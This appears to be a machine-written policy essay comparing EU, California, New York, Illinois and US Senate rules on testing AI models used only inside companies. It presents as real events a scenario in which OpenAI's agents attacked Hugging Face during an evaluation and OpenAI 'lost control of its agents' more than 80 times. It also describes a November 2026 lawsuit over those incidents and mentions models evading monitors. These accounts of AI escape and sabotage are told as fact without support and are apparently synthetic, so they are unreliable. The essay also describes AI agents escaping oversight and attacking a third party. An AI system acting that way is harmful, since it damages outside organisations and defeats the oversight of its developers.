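Companies have been able to choose their own testers partly because the main laws on advanced AI either leave the choice to them or don't require an outside tester. Several of these laws cover models that only staff can use, but they mostly require paperwork: a written safety policy, summaries of risk, and reports of serious incidents. In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and nobody can enforce the White House Accord in court.

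The table compares the rules in the European Union, California and New York with a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The answers on internal use follow Kwon and Casper, who analysed all four as they stood in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Does it reach a model used only internally? | Does it require outside testing? | Who chooses the tester? | What follows a breach? |
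|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably in many cases, but the boundaries are untested | The Code does, with two exceptions; the Act also accepts internal testing | The company | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for safety policies, risk summaries and incident reports | No | No tester required | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
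| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, as in California, if the model has a link to the state | No | No tester required | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| US Senate bill, AIREA | On paper | Yes, in a federal evaluation programme | The government | A ban on release, which does not affect a model that stays inside the company |

### When is a model "on the market"?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software that lets people use it. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. It can put a system into service without selling it, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in Paris a new coding agent has put a system into service.

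The Act's duties for models, however, mention only placing them on the market. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law), a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models in real operational use, because staff nearly always use a model through such a system.

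The European Commission's *General FAQ* has a narrower test. It counts a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights in the EU. A model that answers customers' emails clearly qualifies. A model that only helps researchers train its successor is harder to classify, since its work is essential to a future product but perhaps not to anything now on sale. METR and Stix and colleagues worry most about this use. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, it is also unclear whether anything has happened in the EU. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

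The law also exempts some research. One exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research and development, though Kwon and Casper think it would not protect a company using AI to speed up commercial work. Another covers research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption might apply to an event in Europe similar to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since that attack happened during an evaluation.

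These definitions determine when companies must involve outsiders. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. During development, they may use "lighter-touch" tests that need not meet the standards in the Code's Appendix 3. These tests may be triggered by, for example, the passage of time, more computing power, more users or new tools. Signatories must do a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market.

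The duty to use independent external evaluators is in Appendix 3.5, so it doesn't apply to the lighter tests. If a model is placed on the market only when it is released, external evaluation can wait until then, and a model that never goes on sale may never need it. If internal use counts as placing on the market, the full assessment has to come before staff start using the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the assessment would have been due about six weeks earlier.

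Even then, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model has already proved comparably safe or it can't find any. Those it does use should have adequate access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives examples that include the model's activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is more access than the few days of querying that many testers get. A company that has not signed the Code can try to satisfy the Commission by other means, so the duty to use outside evaluators is not strictly a legal one.

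The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A provider must notify it within two weeks of training passing 10²⁵ computing operations, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before release. But the rule covers models bound for the EU market, so a company might not give notice of a model it never intends to sell.

### California and New York

California first considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (law firm Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). SB 53, which became law in September 2025, focuses on disclosure.

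Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only on release. Large developers have separate duties that cover internal use:

- Their published safety framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.
- They must review their risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".
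- Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must note any connection with internal use.

None of these requirements calls for an outside tester. The state receives the company's summary but not the underlying test results, and SB 53 provides no independent way to check whether the summary is accurate.

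The law also doesn't define "extensively". Only a few OpenAI staff used the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the model was never in extensive use and that this provision didn't require it to review the safeguards first. The requirement for quarterly summaries doesn't depend on extensive use, but these summaries can easily miss a model that a small team uses for a few weeks.

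SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on the investigation. An engineer with other duties who reports that someone has switched off a monitor may not be protected.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law on models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state before developing or operating such a model there, and renew every two years. The state will therefore know which companies to watch, but not which models they have. The Act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

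### Audits and tests

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments). Each developer's published framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

A compliance audit establishes whether a company did what the law and its own policies require, while a model test establishes what the model can do or how it behaves. If Anthropic had promised its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, an auditor would have confirmed that it kept the promise, even though the review was too short. But an auditor might have found out why OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after the June alert, which no model test could explain.

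The Illinois audit's effect will depend on what companies commit to in their frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company did the outside testing it promised before wide internal use, but can check little if the company promised only "appropriate" evaluation. The prospect of an audit therefore gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Annual audits are also slow compared with model development. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months of 2026, and could have started and stopped using all three between two audits.

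### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three ways in which internal models can escape laws meant to control their risks. One is the uncertain scope of the European and Californian rules. AIREA could also fail to control internal models. It would oblige every covered developer to provide code, training data and model weights on request, but its main sanction, a ban on releasing the model, would do little to deter a company that never planned to release it.

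Another gap arises because laws tend to assess a product at one moment, whereas an internal model keeps changing. Staff may train it further on the company's own code, give it new tools or connect it to other agents. The EU's Code requires an updated report when capabilities change materially, and the American state laws let each company define which changes are large enough to disclose. In both cases the company makes the judgement, and small changes can add up. Suppose a model becomes 1% more capable on some measure every working day for 60 days. No single step looks material, but by the end of the quarter the model is

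1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82

times as capable as it was, an increase of 82%.

The hardest gap to close is regulators' lack of information about internal models, which don't generate the complaints, reviews and news reports that products on sale do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's size, abilities and uses to show that the law applies, but often can't demand that information until it has shown this. Under AIREA, a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the government learning of it, unless an employee spoke up.

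This analysis still largely holds, although later rules address parts of it. The Illinois law, which came after it, partly addresses the complaint that nobody independent verifies what companies report. But the audits are only annual, and because they start from the company's own framework, they leave the problem of constant change mostly unsolved. The EU's power to impose fines strengthens existing duties without widening them. Its notification rule helps somewhat with the information problem, but least for models that will never be sold.

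### What companies could report

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies in much detail what a company should disclose about internal models. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on disclosure, propose a list of questions about the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They give priority to four, which they consider valuable and relatively cheap to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
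- Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would publish a general account and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

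The paper discusses companies' likely objections. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy or alarm its rivals into racing. A description of the monitors could help an attacker, or a model, evade them. Splitting the report into public and confidential versions reduces much of this risk, but it does less to prevent embarrassment, because a regulator may still be appalled by the confidential version. Companies also already publish some comparable facts. Anthropic, for example, reported that staff felt Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average.

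Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that outsiders can't verify a report without access to the company. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement leaves a written record that regulators can use later. That seems too optimistic about statements that are accurate but uninformative. Anthropic's public statement in August about its pace of progress is an example, because readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

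The four priorities also focus on what companies plan to do. A description of OpenAI's planned response to alerts would have been falsely reassuring in June. The paper says it would be useful to disclose recent incidents but doesn't include them in its priorities. Asking how many serious alerts there had been and what staff did about each would probably reveal more than any of the four.

The quarterly summaries in California and New York are the obvious place for such answers. In Illinois, a company could write the reports into its framework, and the auditor could then check them against the company's records.

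### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can also be sued over its internal testing under laws not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can be based on a violation of another statute.

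Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed. According to the complaint, the company deliberately removed safeguards that its public models have and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that its testing was secure and closely watched. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

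OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address it. OpenAI has published far more about the attack than the public would have learned from SB 53's summaries. The court has not yet tested the state's allegations.

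The suit also shows how little a regulator may know. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It adds that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and responded largely with already public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even a state that had a subpoena and was asking about a well-publicised attack could not get a full account of what happened inside the company.

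A lawsuit of this kind comes after the harm, but if Bonta wins, developers will have a strong financial reason to check their test environments before putting a dangerous model in them, even where no statute requires it.

### Should the law require outside tests of internal models?

A legal duty has to begin at a defined point, but internal use of a model often starts gradually. A few researchers try it, other teams start using it, and months later the company depends on it. The law has to cover enough internal use that companies can't avoid it by calling everything research, but not so much that it burdens ordinary experiments.

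Kwon and Casper suggest looking at whether the company relies on a model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria target the real danger, but regulators would depend on the company's description. A numerical limit, such as one on the computing power used to run the model, is easier to check but only loosely related to risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the EU's rules for the most advanced models to cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. A sensible law could set a numerical limit to decide which models a company must declare, then decide which of those need testing based on their permissions and uses.

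If outside evaluators had 20 business days with each new model before staff could use it, the company's researchers would get every model four weeks late. That would slow research at a company whose models speed up its own work, and safety researchers would have to wait too. But OpenAI began with a period of restricted use for GPT-6 Astra, and the law could similarly allow restricted use during the test, with broader permissions following the results. Evaluators could also start on a checkpoint while training continued.

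**State access to trade secrets.** Developers reasonably worry that whatever they give a government may leak through a break-in or public-records laws. They worry most about AIREA, because a government copy of a model's weights would be one more target for thieves. But a law can require a company to admit a qualified tester without requiring it to send the weights anywhere. Companies in other industries already share secrets with regulators. Drug companies, for instance, give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed protocols and results before and during their trials.

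Governments also need people who can understand what they receive. When the Code appeared in 2025, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They cited UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, as a model for recruiting staff.

The hardest objection to answer is that the testing methods are immature. Nobody can yet measure alignment reliably, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A law that required models to pass a particular alignment test could give a dangerous model official approval, and companies would learn to train for the test. Rules also change more slowly than models. The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

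The law can avoid much of this by regulating the conditions of testing instead of the result. Appendix 3.5 already does so in part. It requires qualified evaluators with adequate access but doesn't set a passing score. A law could also require outsiders to check simple conditions, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet, before a model is widely used inside the company. That would have addressed several of the failures of 2026 without requiring anyone to decide whether a model was aligned.

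Supporters of a duty also point to the record of voluntary disclosure. Koch and his co-authors argue that companies policing themselves will share only what they want to. They say OpenAI kept quiet about at least one incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others. They are not neutral, but the California complaint describes similar reluctance. This record supports compulsory disclosure and access more than it supports any particular test. A company that is slow to report its failures may still run good tests, but outsiders can't check without a right of access.
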